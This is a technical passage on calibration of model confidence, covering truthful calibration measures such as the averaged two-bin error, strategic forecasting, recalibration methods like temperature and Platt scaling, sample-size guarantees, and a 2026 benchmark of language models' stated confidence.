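Hartline and colleagues make binned calibration error truthful with a small change. In each bin, the evaluator adds up the differences between confidence and outcome and squares the sum, then adds the squares over all bins and divides by n², where n is the total number of answers. The usual squared version of ECE instead divides each bin's square by n × n_b, where n_b is the number of answers in the bin.

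To see why this works, let c_i be the confidence of answer i, y_i its outcome and p_i its actual chance of being correct. The summed error in a bin has an average of Σ(c_i − p_i). If the outcomes are independent, their variances add up, so the summed error has a variance of Σp_i(1 − p_i). The expected square of any quantity is its squared average plus its variance. For one bin,

expected squared sum = (Σ(c_i − p_i))² + Σp_i(1 − p_i)

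Adding up the bins and dividing by n² gives

expected error = (1/n²) Σ_b (Σ_{i in b} (c_i − p_i))² + (1/n²) Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i)

The first term measures bias. It is zero for honest reports and can't be negative. The second term is the sampling error over all n answers, regardless of how the reports sort them into bins. Since no report can change the second term, no report has a lower expected error than the honest one.

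This argument fails if we divide by bin size, because each bin then contributes the average p(1 − p) of its questions, divided by n, and every additional bin raises the total. With exactly 50 questions of each kind, the usual squared error averages 0.0034 for the honest reporter and 0.0017 for the constant reporter. Dividing by n² instead gives 0.0017 for both.

The proof assumes that the bins don't depend on the outcomes, though they may depend on the confidences. It therefore doesn't cover the sweep from the previous section, which uses the outcomes to choose the number of bins. The proof also assumes that the outcomes are independent. Ten answers to the same question are correlated, and this correlation increases the variance only when the answers share a bin. A model could lower its expected error by giving them slightly different confidences that fall into different bins. Keeping one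 answer per question avoids this.

A truthful measure of this type can still be useless. With a single bin, for example, it misses errors that cancel, as ECE does. Hartline and colleagues offer two better choices, one of which sorts the answers into bins of equal size, with the number of bins growing as the cube root of n.

### The averaged two-bin error

The other choice uses two bins and a movable boundary. For a boundary q, one bin holds the answers with confidence below q and the other holds the rest. The averaged two-bin error (ATB) is the average over all q from 0 to 1:

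ATB = average over q of (1/n²) × [(Σ_{c_i < q} (c_i − y_i))² + (Σ_{c_i ≥ q} (c_i − y_i))²]

In the test with 43 and 27 correct answers, the honest reporter's summed errors are +2 and −2. A boundary between 0.5 and 0.9 separates the two groups, so the squared sums add up to 4 + 4 = 8. Any other boundary puts all the answers in one bin, where the errors cancel to 0. The ATB is therefore 0.4 × 8/10,000 = 0.00032.

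The constant reporter still gets 0 on this test, but truthfulness concerns the average over many tests. The two reporters tie on average if every test has exactly 50 questions of each kind, but the honest reporter does better when the questions are drawn at random. For example, a test might have 55 of the easier questions, which raises the expected number of correct answers to 72. The honest reporter's confidences also add up to 72, while the constant reporter's still add up to 70. Such mismatches add 0.0004 to the constant reporter's average error. Hartline and colleagues prove that honest reporting is the only way to get the lowest expected error when questions are drawn at random. They also prove that a perfectly calibrated reporter's expected ATB equals its expected Brier score divided by n.

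| Reporter | Average measured ECE, 100 questions | Average ATB, 100 questions | ATB, unlimited questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.045 | 0.0017 | 0 |
| Constant | 0.037 | 0.0021 | 0 |
| Overconfident | 0.195 | 0.037 | 0.035 |

With a small sample, even the honest reporter's ATB is above zero. Here it is 0.0017 in squared units, and its square root, 0.041, is about the size of the honest reporter's measured ECE. But no other report can have a lower ATB on average.

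The incentive is weak on any single test. Across 100-question tests, the honest reporter's ATB has a standard deviation of about 0.002, which is five times its average advantage over the constant reporter. The constant reporter gets the lower ATB on roughly half of these tests.

Unlike ECE, ATB changes gradually as confidences change. If a model's confidences move by an average of 0.01, its ATB moves by at most 0.06. A version that uses absolute values instead of squares is always between one third and three times the distance from calibration, under a slightly weaker definition of that distance. Hartline and colleagues call it somewhat surprising that two bins are enough for this, since fewer bins usually let more errors cancel.

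This gradual change makes ATB poor at detecting errors that reverse direction within a narrow range of confidence. In the earlier example of a bin that hides miscalibration, two groups with confidences of 0.82 and 0.88 are each off by 0.10 in opposite directions. Only boundaries between 0.82 and 0.88 separate the groups, so the ATB is 0.0003 even with unlimited data. On 100 questions, sampling error alone adds 0.0011. The problem is relevant to many classifiers because most of their confidences fall in a narrow range near 1.

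### When the model chooses the answer it is judged on

The derivation treats each p_i as fixed, but when a model gives its own answer, that answer determines p_i. The sampling term p_i(1 − p_i) is smallest for answers that are almost certainly right or almost certainly wrong.

Lu and colleagues construct a case in which this rewards bad answers. Every question has ten options, three of which have chances of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 of being correct, while the others have none. A model that reports these chances picks the first option with confidence 0.5. On 100 questions, its expected truthful error is 0.5 × 0.5/100 = 0.0025. Another model reports a probability of 0.1 for every option, and its tie-breaking rule selects the option whose chance is 0.1. That confidence is also perfectly calibrated, but the expected error is lower, at 0.1 × 0.9/100 = 0.0009. The second model looks better calibrated because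 its answers are usually wrong.

Their correction adds the share of wrong answers, divided by n:

corrected error = (1/n²) Σ_b (Σ_{i in b} (c_i − y_i))² + (1/n) × (1 − accuracy)

For an answer with chance p of being correct, the part of the expected error that doesn't depend on the stated confidence is now [p(1 − p) + (1 − p)]/n² = (1 − p²)/n². This falls as p rises, so a model does best by choosing the most likely answer and reporting its actual chance of being correct. In the example, the honest model's expected error becomes 0.0075 and the other model's 0.0099.

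The added term is at most 1/n, so it shrinks toward zero as tests get larger, but it can make up most of the total on small ones. In the running example with 100 questions, it contributes 0.003 of the honest reporter's total of 0.0047.

The correction is unnecessary when a model gives a probability for every option and the evaluator checks all of them, because the model can't influence any option's chance of being correct. Lu and colleagues compute the truthful error separately for each option and call the average the classwise error. This suits multiple-choice tests but not open questions, which have no fixed list of options.

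### Rankings that change with the number of bins

Lu and colleagues tested whether truthful measures give more stable rankings, using CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories. They trained nine image classifiers, saved versions of each throughout training, and recalibrated every version on 5,000 images. They then ranked the versions by calibration error on another 5,000 images, using different numbers of bins.

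The table shows the rank correlation between the results with 5 bins and with 2,000 bins. A value of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse order. The first column compares versions of a single architecture (a small network called MobileNetV3) trained on different-sized subsets of the data. The second column compares versions of all nine architectures.

| Measure | One architecture | Nine architectures |
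|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ECE | −0.285 | 0.624 |
| Squared confidence error, uncorrected | −0.115 | 0.608 |
| Corrected confidence error | 0.272 | 0.760 |
| Classwise error | 0.895 | 0.907 |

Changing the number of bins tends to reverse how ordinary ECE ranks versions of a single architecture. With 2,000 bins, ECE has a rank correlation of 0.972 with the share of misclassified images, so the less accurate versions look worse calibrated. This happens because 2,000 bins for 5,000 images leaves many bins with only a few answers, and measured ECE approaches the average distance between confidence and outcome, which depends heavily on accuracy. With five bins, the correlation is −0.277, and the more accurate versions tend to look worse calibrated.

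Lu and colleagues conclude that the reversal is an artifact of a measure that isn't truthful. That is plausible with 2,000 bins but less so with five, where each bin holds about 1,000 images and sampling error is small. More accurate versions may really have been slightly less well calibrated.

The truthful measures are also stable partly because they reflect accuracy. The corrected confidence error includes the share of wrong answers. For a calibrated model, the expected classwise error is proportional to the Brier score over all classes, regardless of the number of bins. All the versions were close to calibrated after recalibration, so the truthful measures largely ranked them by proper scores. But within the one architecture, the rankings from the corrected confidence error agreed only weakly with each other, at 0.272.

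The theory behind the stable rankings requires the models' remaining miscalibration to be small compared with the differences in their proper scores. Lu and colleagues warn that language models may not meet this condition after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, which can leave their confidences poorly calibrated.

### Could a proper score do the same job?

The Brier score is truthful and needs no bins. Haghtalab and colleagues still see a need for a truthful calibration measure, because a proper score doesn't tend to zero for a calibrated forecaster. Someone who forecasts fair coin flips at 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25 after any number of flips, although there is nothing to improve. The constant and overconfident reporters have almost the same expected Brier score (0.21 and 0.219), but with unlimited questions their ATB values are 0 and 0.035.

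The reliability term of the Brier score, used alone to measure calibration, rewards coarse confidence reports just as ECE does. Estimating it from a finite test means comparing confidence with accuracy in bins, which gives a squared version of ECE.

However, the Brier score gives a much stronger incentive to report honestly. The honest reporter's expected advantage over the constant reporter is 0.04 on a test of any size. With ATB the advantage is 0.04/n, which is 0.0004 for 100 questions and 0.000004 for 10,000. It shrinks because both reporters are calibrated, and a calibration measure must approach zero for both as the test grows. Developers should therefore use a proper score to train models or choose between them. ATB is better suited to checking whether the chosen model's confidences match its accuracy.

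### Forecasts made in sequence

So far the model has given all its confidences before learning any outcomes. A weather forecaster sees yesterday's weather before making today's forecast, and can misreport today's probability to offset the calibration error caused by yesterday's bad luck.

Haghtalab and colleagues illustrate this with blocks of three events, in which the first is a fair coin flip, the second never happens and the third always happens. An honest forecaster reports 0.5, 0 and 1. Over 100 blocks, the share of heads will differ somewhat from one half, so the honest forecaster's measured ECE averages about 0.013. A strategic forecaster also starts each block with 0.5. If the coin lands heads, it gives 0.5 again to the event it knows won't happen. If the coin lands tails, it gives 0.5 to the event it knows will happen. Exactly half of the events forecast at 0.5 then occur, and the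 measured ECE is zero.

ATB doesn't protect against this. Its expected value is 0.00028 for the honest forecaster and zero for the strategic one. This is possible because the proof that ATB is truthful applies only when reports don't depend on earlier outcomes. The problem also isn't limited to contrived events. Haghtalab and colleagues show that for any independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, a strategic forecaster can keep its total smooth calibration error far below the honest forecaster's, which grows with the square root of the number of events.

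One remedy is to compute the smooth calibration error on a random subset of the forecasts, where each forecast has an even chance of inclusion, and to average over all possible subsets. A strategic forecaster then doesn't know which past errors will count, so it can't reliably offset them. Under this measure, honest forecasting has an expected error within a constant factor of the lowest that any strategy can achieve. This guarantee is weaker than full truthfulness, since a forecaster may still lower its expected error by misreporting.

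Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, add the requirement that a low error should protect people who act on the forecasts. Their measure adds up the errors of all forecasts at or below a cutoff, choosing the cutoff that gives the largest total, again on random subsets. For independent events, the error from honest forecasting is within a constant factor of the error from the best strategy. For events that depend on earlier ones, they prove that any measure that protects every decision-maker and gives a low error to someone who forecasts fair coins at 0.5 will, in some cases, give strategic forecasting a much lower error than honest forecasting. These requirements conflict because a tiny change in a forecast can reverse a decision. The conflict mostly disappears if a little random noise affects each event's probability, so that probabilities rarely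 fall exactly on a decision threshold.

It remained unclear whether a measure without this extra requirement could be exactly truthful. Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, prove that it can't, even for independent events, if it must also tend to zero for calibrated forecasts and stay above zero for miscalibrated ones. Their simplest example, which assumes that the order of the forecasts doesn't affect the measure, is a run of fair coin flips followed by an equally long run of events that are certain to happen. With ten of each, there is a 1 in 1,024 chance that all the coins land tails. The honest forecaster then has ten forecasts of 0.5 for events that didn't happen and ten correct forecasts of 1. A forecaster that keeps forecasting 0.5 in this one case looks perfectly calibrated, because 10 of its 20 events happened. If it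 is honest in every other case, it has a lower expected error than the honest forecaster, at least when the runs are long enough for the measure to distinguish the two records.

Such opportunities are so rare that they hardly matter in practice. Gokul and colleagues also construct measures for which honest forecasting is extremely close to the best strategy, and the relative gap shrinks almost exponentially as the number of forecasts grows. They start with an ordinary measure such as the smooth calibration error, subtract an allowance for sampling error, and replace negative results with zero. They then add the Brier score with a small weight that shrinks as the sequence gets longer. With the allowance, an honest forecaster rarely has any error to hide, and the Brier score penalizes a forecast of 0.5 for an event that is certain to happen.

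## Why the true calibration error does not reach zero either

The constant reporter, which gives every answer a confidence of 0.7, has a true ECE of zero only if its overall accuracy is exactly 0.7. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, point out that finite data can only approximate even this one number. If the reporter instead sets its confidence by estimating its accuracy from 100 graded answers, the estimate is off by 0.037 on average, and this difference is its true ECE. With 10,000 graded answers, the average difference is still 0.004.

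The mix of questions must also stay the same. If the harder group's share rises from 50% to 80%, overall accuracy falls to 0.58 and the constant reporter's true ECE rises to 0.12. The honest reporter (0.9 on the easier group, 0.5 on the harder one) still has an ECE of zero, because each confidence still matches its group's accuracy.

Giving every answer the same confidence provides no resolution, even when it keeps the calibration error low. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, recommend it only when there are very few graded answers, around 150. It is harder to keep the error low while giving different confidences to answers with different chances of being right.

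### What minimizing a proper loss achieves

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that minimizing a proper loss, such as the log loss, does not always give well-calibrated predictions. The actual probabilities minimize any proper loss, but a real model can't represent every possible pattern of probabilities. Training finds, at best, the lowest loss among the patterns it can represent. The user guide of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, nevertheless gives minimizing the log loss as the reason its logistic regression is well calibrated.

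Błasiok and colleagues show that, under a strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no remapping of its confidences would lower its expected loss. A remapping is a rule that depends only on the confidence, not on the question, such as "replace every 0.8 with 0.5". If the model is calibrated, answers with confidence 0.8 are correct 80 percent of the time, so 0.8 is the best confidence to report for them. If only 50 percent are correct, replacing 0.8 with 0.5 lowers the expected loss.

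Logistic regression can fail this condition. In an example by Błasiok and colleagues, half of the cases are negative, with a measurement x spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half are positive, with x spread evenly from −1 to 3. The actual chance of a positive case is therefore 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these three steps. The best curve gives a probability of about 0.79 at x = 0.9, where the actual chance is 0.5, and its true ECE is about 0.12. Logistic regression could also predict 0.5 everywhere, which would be perfectly calibrated, but the S-shaped curve has a lower loss.

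For models that are only nearly calibrated, Błasiok and colleagues consider gradual remappings, in which the adjustment never changes faster than the confidence itself. Call the largest drop in the Brier score from such a remapping the gain. Then

(smooth calibration error)² ≤ gain ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error

The overconfident reporter gives 0.99 and 0.8 where the chances are 0.9 and 0.5. It has a smooth calibration error of 0.195 and a gain of 0.049, which lies between 0.038 and 0.39.

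The square on the left helps explain why training leaves some miscalibration behind. If all the honest reporter's confidences were 0.05 too high, its Brier score would be only 1.5 percent worse. Training that stops slightly too early can easily leave an error of that size.

Unlike logistic regression, a deep network can use a few extra layers to compute a gradual remapping of its predicted probabilities. If a simple remapping would noticeably lower the loss, further training would probably have found it. Błasiok and colleagues offer this as an informal explanation of why many modern networks are fairly well calibrated without any correction. The explanation applies to the probabilities that the loss scores, which for a language model in pretraining are those of the next token.

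### From training questions to new questions

Błasiok and colleagues assume that training minimizes the loss on the whole population of questions. Real training minimizes it on a finite set, and a model can be calibrated on that set but not on new questions. Carrell and colleagues separate the two parts:

test ECE ≤ training ECE + |test ECE − training ECE|

Carrell and colleagues call the last term the calibration generalization gap. In their experiments with image classifiers, the training ECE was close to zero for nearly every design, even when the classifier still made many training errors, so almost all of the test ECE came from the gap. The gap was no larger than the difference between the test and training error rates. If this pattern holds, a model that is wrong on 1 percent of its training questions and 10 percent of new ones has a calibration gap of at most 9 percentage points. They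 observed this pattern but did not prove it, and they say it has exceptions.

One of their classifiers trained repeatedly on the same 10,000 images. Early on, its test ECE was below 0.05, although it misclassified more than 20 percent of the test images. As it memorized the training images, its test error fell but its test ECE rose, until the two were almost equal. A model that answers every training question correctly can still lower its training loss by moving its confidence toward 1. It is then nearly certain of every answer it gives to new questions, so its calibration error is about the same as its error rate.

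Guo and colleagues had seen part of this in 2017, when one image classifier's log loss on test images rose late in training while its error rate fell from 29 to 27 percent. Stopping training at the lowest error rate therefore produces a more overconfident model than stopping at the lowest log loss.

Repeated training on a small dataset also raised the ECE of a recent text model. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned Laya, a model with about 395 million parameters that picks one of several given options, such as the department that should handle a support ticket. With 143 training examples, 54 passes over the data instead of 4 raised ECE from 6.7 to 20.6 percent. Accuracy rose only from 74.3 to 76.2 percent, which could be chance. With 564 examples, 20 passes instead of 4 raised ECE from 5.3 to 13.1 percent. Each figure comes from a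 single run, but the increases in ECE are large.

### Three ways to recalibrate

Recalibration applies the remapping that training missed, without changing the model. A developer collects graded answers that the model did not train on, fits a mapping from stated confidence to accuracy, and uses it to adjust the stated confidence of all later answers.

Temperature scaling fits one number, T. It converts each confidence c to its log-odds, ln(c/(1 − c)), divides by T, and converts the result back to a confidence. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on the graded answers. A T above 1 moves confidences toward 0.5, and a T below 1 moves them away. For a model that chooses among several options, the method divides every option's score by T before turning the scores into probabilities, so the chosen option stays the same.

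Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b. It multiplies the log-odds by a and then adds b, so it can also shift all confidences up or down. Both methods need a cap on verbalized confidence because the log-odds of 1 are infinite.

Histogram binning sorts the graded answers into bins by confidence and computes the share of correct answers in each bin. It then replaces any later confidence that falls into a bin with that bin's share. Isotonic regression is similar, but it fits the bin edges to the data and never lets the new confidence fall as the old one rises.

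The table shows what the three methods do to the overconfident reporter with unlimited graded answers.

| Method | 0.99 becomes | 0.8 becomes | True ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.195 |
| Temperature scaling, T = 2.5 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.087 |
| Platt scaling, a = 0.68, b = −0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Histogram binning, two bins | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |

Temperature scaling fails here because it can't move a confidence to 0.5 or past it. A high temperature can bring 0.8 close to 0.5, but it also pulls 0.99 far below 0.9. The limit at 0.5 matters for hard questions, where a stated 0.8 may need to become 0.3. Platt scaling succeeds because its two parameters are enough to correct two confidence levels. With three or more levels, it usually leaves some error.

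Histogram binning can correct any pattern of errors across bins, but it gives every answer in a bin the same confidence, so it loses any differences in confidence within the bin. None of the methods can add resolution that the original confidences lacked.

### How many graded answers a correction needs

With finite data, a developer fits the mapping to chance variation as well as to real miscalibration. If histogram binning uses 50 graded answers from each of the overconfident reporter's two groups, the new confidences will differ by chance from the true accuracies of 0.9 and 0.5, giving an average true ECE of 0.045. This equals the honest reporter's small-sample floor, but here the chance gaps are built into the new confidences, so a larger test set will not remove them.

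The error grows with the square root of the number of bins, because each bin has fewer answers from which to estimate its accuracy. Gupta and Ramdas prove that for B equally filled bins and n graded answers, the expected true ECE after histogram binning is at most about √(B/(2n)) for any data. They also suggest how many bins to use. The third column below gives their upper bound on the error in any bin, which holds with 90 percent probability.

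| Graded answers | Suggested bins | Largest error in any bin | Bound on expected ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.12 | 0.050 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 0.08 | 0.032 |
| 20,000 | 22 | 0.06 | 0.023 |

The guarantees are conservative. With ten bins, they require about 1,500 answers to keep 90 percent of predictions within 0.1 of the actual rate, but 500 were enough in a test by Gupta and Ramdas on credit-card defaults.

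Temperature and Platt scaling need less data because they fit only one or two numbers. Kumar and colleagues show that the number of answers needed to get within ε of the best achievable error is proportional to 1/ε² for these methods and to B/ε² for histogram binning with B bins. They propose combining the two approaches by fitting a smooth curve and then replacing its values in each bin with their average. With 100 bins, the combined method's calibration error on a standard image dataset was 35 percent lower than histogram binning's.

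Guo and colleagues compared these methods on image and text classifiers. The table gives the measured ECE in percent for three of their tests. Matrix scaling extends Platt scaling to many categories by fitting a grid of numbers.

| Test | Before | Temperature scaling | Histogram binning | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images in 100 categories, 110-layer network | 16.5 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 25.5 |
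| News articles in 20 categories | 8.0 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 9.1 |
| Reuters articles in 8 categories | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

With 100 categories, matrix scaling had to fit about 10,000 parameters on only 5,000 images, and it made calibration worse. On the Reuters articles, where the classifier was already well calibrated, none of these three methods improved its calibration. These classifiers are from 2017, but the trade-off between flexibility and data applies to any model.

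Khan and Misri's study includes much smaller corrections. Laya's training program holds back a tenth of the examples and uses them to fit a separate temperature for each type of question. With 143 examples, it had only 14 to fit all the temperatures, and ECE was 6.7 percent, compared with 7.0 percent when it had all 2,818 examples and held back about 280. The smaller held-out set did no visible harm, but this may have been luck, since 14 answers determine even a model's overall accuracy only to within about 12 points. The model itself also differed between these runs, and ECE at the sizes in between ranged from 4.1 to 9.6 percent with no steady trend. After the 54 passes described above, temperatures fitted in the same way left an ECE of 20.6 percent.

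Recalibration also reproduces grading errors. If a grader marks one answer in ten incorrectly at random, answers with a 0.9 chance of being correct will be marked correct only 82 percent of the time. A mapping fitted to these grades will give those answers a confidence of 0.82, however many answers the grader has marked. Khan and Misri saw something similar when they corrupted 20 percent of Laya's labels at random, including those used to fit the temperatures. On correctly labeled test questions, its average confidence was 12 points below its accuracy. They could not tell how much of this gap came from the temperatures and how much from training on wrong labels.

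### Guarantees without assumptions

Gupta and colleagues prove that recalibrating a model with temperature or Platt scaling cannot guarantee a small true calibration error for every possible dataset, even with unlimited graded answers.

This is because these methods give different outputs for different inputs. If a model's confidences are fine-grained, no two answers may ever share one. Suppose a model gives many answers with confidences between 0.69 and 0.71. In one world, each answer has a 0.7 chance of being correct. In another, answers at 70 percent of the exact confidence values are always correct and the rest are always wrong, so that 0.7012 might always be correct and 0.7013 always wrong. The true ECE is close to zero in the first world and 0.42 in the second, yet a list of graded answers looks the same in both, because each exact confidence appears at most once. An upper bound on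 the error that holds with 90 percent probability in both worlds therefore can't be below 0.2.

Histogram binning avoids the problem because many answers share each new confidence, so one can estimate their accuracy. A model that gives only whole percentages also avoids it, provided each percentage appears often enough.

Nobody expects a real model to behave like the second world. If accuracy changes gradually with confidence, answers at 0.7012 provide evidence about answers at 0.7013, and a guarantee becomes possible. But Kumar and colleagues note that no finite dataset can verify that assumption. The theorem therefore limits what developers can prove about temperature scaling, but gives little information about how large the method's error is in practice.

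### When the questions change

Guo and colleagues assume that the graded answers and the later questions come from the same population. A mapping can fail badly when the populations differ. The mapping that corrects the overconfident reporter, for example, turns 0.99 into 0.9 and 0.8 into 0.5. Suppose we apply it to an easier and a harder set of questions, and the reporter states the same two confidences on each set, equally often.

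| New questions | Actual chance at 0.99 | Actual chance at 0.8 | ECE without mapping | ECE with mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.195 | 0 |
| Harder | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.395 | 0.20 |
| Easier | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.035 | 0.16 |

On the harder questions, the mapping helps but corrects too little of the overconfidence. On the easier ones, it makes calibration much worse, because it corrects for overconfidence that has mostly disappeared.

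A change in the mixture of questions is easier to handle if each question's own chance of being answered correctly stays the same. Gupta and colleagues weight each graded answer by how much more common its kind of question has become. When the harder group grows from 50 to 80 percent of the questions, each graded answer from that group gets a weight of 1.6 and each one from the easier group a weight of 0.4. The constant reporter had 45 correct answers among the 50 easier questions and 25 among the 50 harder ones, so the weighted share is

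(0.4 × 45 + 1.6 × 25) / (0.4 × 50 + 1.6 × 50) = 0.58

which is its accuracy on the new mixture. The method needs the weights, which developers can sometimes estimate from ungraded new questions. It also needs more data when the mixture changes a lot. The error bound that Gupta and colleagues prove grows with the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest possible weights, which is 16 in this example. And weighting can't help if the new questions are of a kind that the graded answers didn't include.

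### Errors within subgroups

A model can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated on every subject. Suppose half of its answers are about history and half about medicine, and it assigns each a confidence of 0.7. If 85 percent of the history answers and 55 percent of the medical answers are correct, then 70 percent of all answers are correct and the true ECE is zero. But for a doctor who asks only medical questions, the model is overconfident by 15 points.

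The usual recalibration methods can't correct this error. *Local Calibration* (2021) describes them all as learning one simple transformation of the confidences to reduce the overall ECE. The overall ECE is already zero here, and any single transformation gives both kinds of 0.7 prediction the same new confidence.

A developer can fit a separate mapping for each subject, but each mapping then has less data. With 1,000 graded answers, ten equally filled bins and confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1, histogram binning leaves an average true ECE of about 0.032. If the answers divide equally among five subjects, each mapping has only 200, and the average error within a subject rises to 0.071. The developer also has to choose the groups in advance, and users may differ in ways those groups don't capture, such as how they phrase their questions.

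### Round numbers and verbal scales

Many prompts ask a model for a round percentage or a phrase such as "very likely". Rounding can add calibration error, depending on how the model's actual chances of being correct are distributed.

If these chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the model rounds them to the nearest tenth, the rounding errors mostly average out. Answers rounded to 0.7 have chances between 0.65 and 0.75, which average 0.7. Only the two ends are off. For example, answers rounded to 1 have chances between 0.95 and 1, which average 0.975. The true ECE is 0.0025, and rounding raises the Brier score by only about 0.0008, though a stated 1 still gets an infinite log score if the answer is wrong.

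Rounding errors don't average out when the answers' chances of being correct cluster. If every answer has a 0.93 chance of being correct, rounding to 0.9 gives a true ECE of 0.03. On a scale with only 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the honest reporter has to round 0.9 to 1, and its ECE rises from 0 to 0.05. Rounding at random doesn't help. A model that reports 0.93 as 0.9 seven times out of ten and as 1 the other three gives the right confidence on average, but its answers at 0.9 and at 1 are both correct 93 percent of the time. Its true ECE is 0.042, higher than the 0.03 it would get by always reporting 0.9.

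A developer can remove this kind of error by changing what each step of the scale means. If 93 percent of the answers that a model labels "very likely" are correct, then "very likely" should stand for 0.93. The scale is still coarse, so it loses resolution. Like any other recalibration, the new meaning must be estimated from data and can become inaccurate when the questions change.

### When an adversary chooses the outcomes

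Some of the best-known limits on calibration come from a game between a forecaster and an adversary. In each of T rounds, the forecaster gives a probability that an event will happen, and the adversary simultaneously decides whether it does. Both know the full history and may make random choices. The error for each probability is the absolute difference between the number of events that happened when the forecaster gave that probability and the number expected. The sum of these errors, divided by T, is the measured ECE with a separate bin for each probability.

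The adversary can keep a deterministic forecaster's ECE at 0.5 or above. It can work out each forecast in advance, then make the event happen if the forecast is below 0.5 and not happen otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 0.5, and errors at the same forecast value all have the same sign, so they don't cancel when averaged.

Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who randomizes can push the ECE toward zero against any adversary. Over T forecasts, the total calibration error grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the ECE shrinks at least as fast as 1/T^(1/3). A rough calculation gives the same rate. If the forecaster uses m evenly spaced probabilities, rounding contributes a total error of about T/m. Each probability is used about T/m times, so chance adds an error of about √(T/m) for each one, or √(mT) in all. The two errors are equal when m is about T^(1/3), which makes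 each about T^(2/3).

Hart gave an argument for why such a forecaster can exist. If the forecaster knew how the adversary randomizes, it could state the resulting probability of the event and be well calibrated. The minimax theorem from game theory turns this into a randomized strategy that works without that knowledge. A forecaster can therefore have a low ECE without understanding the events it predicts.

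The exact rate at which the total calibration error grows with the number of rounds T is still unknown. Even if the outcomes are fair coin flips, the total error is of order √T. Dagan and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, report that this was the best lower bound for two decades, until Qiao and Valiant raised it to T^0.528 in 2021. Dagan and colleagues lowered the upper bound for the first time, to T^(2/3 − ε) for some small positive ε. They also proved a new lower bound, which holds even if the adversary ignores the forecasts. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) gives it as T^0.54389. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) presents a faster algorithm with an upper bound of the same form. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (2026) looks for a value of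 the exponent, which the original proof did not state.

Even in this game, the unavoidable error becomes small over many rounds. After a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, an error of T^(2/3) corresponds to an ECE of 0.01, and an error of T^0.54389 corresponds to about 0.002.

These bounds describe a worst case that differs from testing a language model on a fixed set of questions. The answers in a test set don't depend on the model's past confidences, and nobody chooses them to make it look miscalibrated. The model also usually gets no feedback on its answers between questions, so it can't correct itself as it goes, as the forecaster does. If a model has an ECE of 0.1 on a fixed test of 10,000 questions, the likely causes are its training, its recalibration data or a change in the questions.

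## How well current language models are calibrated

Some of the first tests found language models well calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that large models' token probabilities closely matched their accuracy on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) gave an ECE of 0.007 on part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, after pretraining, and 0.074 after the further training that made the model a chatbot. In the same year, Tian and colleagues published the result discussed earlier, which favored verbalized confidence, while Xiong and colleagues found verbalized confidence generally too high. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies often withhold token probabilities, so most 2026 tests of leading commercial models ask the model to state its confidence.

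### A test that includes unknowable facts

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. The questions fall into four groups of 50. One group asks where objects end up after a series of movements, another needs exact arithmetic, and a third asks for a particular word in a well-known book. The last group asks for facts a model could hardly know, such as the color of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a given day. The prompt explained that a confidence of 100 means certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among the four options.

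The table gives results for eight of the models and one human volunteer. The fourth column is the Brier score each would have received by stating its overall accuracy every time, as the constant reporter does.

| Respondent | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score of a constant report | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.827 | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
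| Human volunteer | 0.705 | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 0.766 | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.673 | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.694 | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.606 | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.578 | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

Someone who guesses at random and always states 25 percent confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. The last five models in the table did worse, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat as a sign of poor calibration. But a model can do worse than this baseline without being poorly calibrated. A random guesser is wrong three times out of four, so its outcomes are easier to predict than those of a model that is right 60 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better than if they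 had always stated their overall accuracy as their confidence, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about the same. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse. Nearly all its confidences were either close to 25 percent or above 80 percent, and its high-confidence answers were often wrong.

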